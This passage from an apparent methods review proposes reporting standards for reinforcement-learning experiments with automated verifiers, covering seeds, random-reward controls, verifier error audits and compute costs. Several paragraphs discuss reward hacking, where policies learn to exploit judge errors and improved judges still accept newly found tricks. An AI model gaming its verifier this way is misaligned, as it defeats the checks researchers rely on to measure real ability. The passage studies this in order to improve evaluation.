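Tu and colleagues propose a different minimum standard. It requires equal sampling budgets, at least three seeds, a check for contamination and at least one clean test set. If a judge grades the responses, researchers must also show how much the scores change when they alter the judge's prompt.

Their evidence comes partly from retesting published models under common settings. In their main comparison, 8 of 14 reported scores were higher than the retested ones and 6 were lower. The largest difference was 15.8 points, for a small model on AIME 2024. The results show that scores depend on test settings, but not that reported scores are always too high.

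Tu and colleagues' standard also covers a failure that Gupta and Joshi's doesn't directly address, in which a model scores higher because it declines to answer less often. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unanswered, and DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. Tu and colleagues therefore require reporting accuracy on the questions that both models attempted, which rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. In their smaller Qwen examples, however, models trained by imitation alone already showed most of the fall in unanswered questions, so reinforcement learning can't be the main cause there. Unlike Gupta and Joshi's protocol, their standard doesn't require the training verifier's error rates or a random-reward run.

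General templates for documenting AI evaluations include some of the same items. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) covers repeated runs and agreement between model judges and people, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers random baselines and contamination. Neither is specific to verifiers, but a team could use them to document the final test.

Gupta and Joshi present their October 2026 protocol as a recommendation and do not report that any conference, laboratory or standards body has adopted it. Peer reviewers can still enforce parts of such a protocol. The counterexample team thanks its reviewers at ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to computational linguistics conferences, for requesting more seeds, a second model family and a stronger verifier audit.

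### Objections to stricter standards

A team has to measure its own verifier's errors to know whether the verifier is good enough. Plesner and colleagues' results with random errors and Zhang's with weak tests support the view that imperfect verifiers often are. But Zhang could reach that conclusion only after measuring the false positives and testing the policies on other problems. Even in Plesner and colleagues' study, according to Gupta and Joshi, training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached a plateau, with a best reward of 0.704 compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Zhu and Kang also found clear harm from wrong reference answers.

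Compute is a more serious obstacle. Each reinforcement learning run in the counterexample paper took about nine hours on one consumer graphics card, so a random-reward control with four seeds would add about 36 hours. A typical large *Olmo 3* run took about 1,000 seconds per training step. At that rate, the 2,300 steps used for the 32-billion-parameter model would take about 27 days on 28 multi-processor machines. Coin-flip rewards would save little compute, because generating responses uses most of it.

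A large project could run the tested reward and the control for a few hundred steps from the same checkpoint. This would show whether early gains depend on the verdicts, but not what happens later. Stating the verifier's settings, saving its verdicts and labelling a sample need no extra training.

Hard domains may have no oracle. A stronger judge is only a partial substitute, because a policy can learn to exploit its errors too. Better verdicts also don't help if the criteria are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment with a strong judge, in which other judges working without the grading criteria preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Researchers can have experts review a sample, or include some problems with known answers. They should report the result as agreement with the experts or the known answers, and treat the verifier's error rate elsewhere as unknown.

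Developers might also overfit a public verifier benchmark by fixing only the errors it contains. The study with ten runs provides some evidence for this concern. Training the judge to reject known tricks cut average false positives from 655 to 42, but when the researchers searched for new tricks, the improved judges still accepted between 8.75% and 31% of them. Testing on fresh responses from the current policy and keeping some attacks secret both reduce this risk. Secrecy makes the test harder to reproduce, a trade-off that *Evaluation Cards* asks evaluators to explain.

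Companies may want to keep their verifiers private because the code is valuable or publishing it would help others exploit it. They could still publish the verifier's false positive and false negative rates, the number of labelled responses and how those responses were chosen. An outside reviewer could label the sample under a confidentiality agreement. Readers would then have evidence about the verifier's accuracy without seeing its code, though they couldn't repeat the audit.

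### A suggested minimum and a fuller version

The table lists a suggested minimum standard for a small laboratory and a fuller one for a large training run. Both are based on the evidence above, but neither is established, and the numbers are a compromise between precision and cost.

| Item | Small laboratory | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, settings and any prompt | The same, with a record of changes during training |
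| Error rates | Label 100 accepted and 100 rejected responses at the start and again at the end | Label 500 of each at the start and end, with smaller samples at least every 50 steps |
| Oracle reward | Estimate it from the same labels | Track it throughout training |
| Repeats | Three seeds for each reward, all reported | At least five seeds on a smaller model, with a clear statement if the final model had only one run |
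| Controls | Random and format rewards | The same, plus the most trusted reward available |
| Model families | Two | Three, at the smaller scale |
| Final test | At least one benchmark newer than the model | New private problems and a test of memorisation |
| Release | All audited responses and verdicts | The same, or an outside review if they are confidential |

The labels need to come from people or from a check independent of the verifier. In both versions, the team should also save the overall acceptance rate, which it needs to turn the two samples into error rates.

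If 5 of 100 accepted responses are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 2% to 11%. The small version can therefore detect a serious fault but can't reliably distinguish a good verifier from a slightly better one. With 25 errors in 500, the interval narrows to about 3% to 7%.

For a project on the scale of the counterexample paper, testing three rewards with three seeds on two model families would take 18 runs, or about 162 hours on one graphics card. Labelling 400 responses from one run at three minutes each would take another 20 hours. A laboratory that can't complete all the runs should keep the labels and the random-reward control for one model family, and limit its claims to that family.
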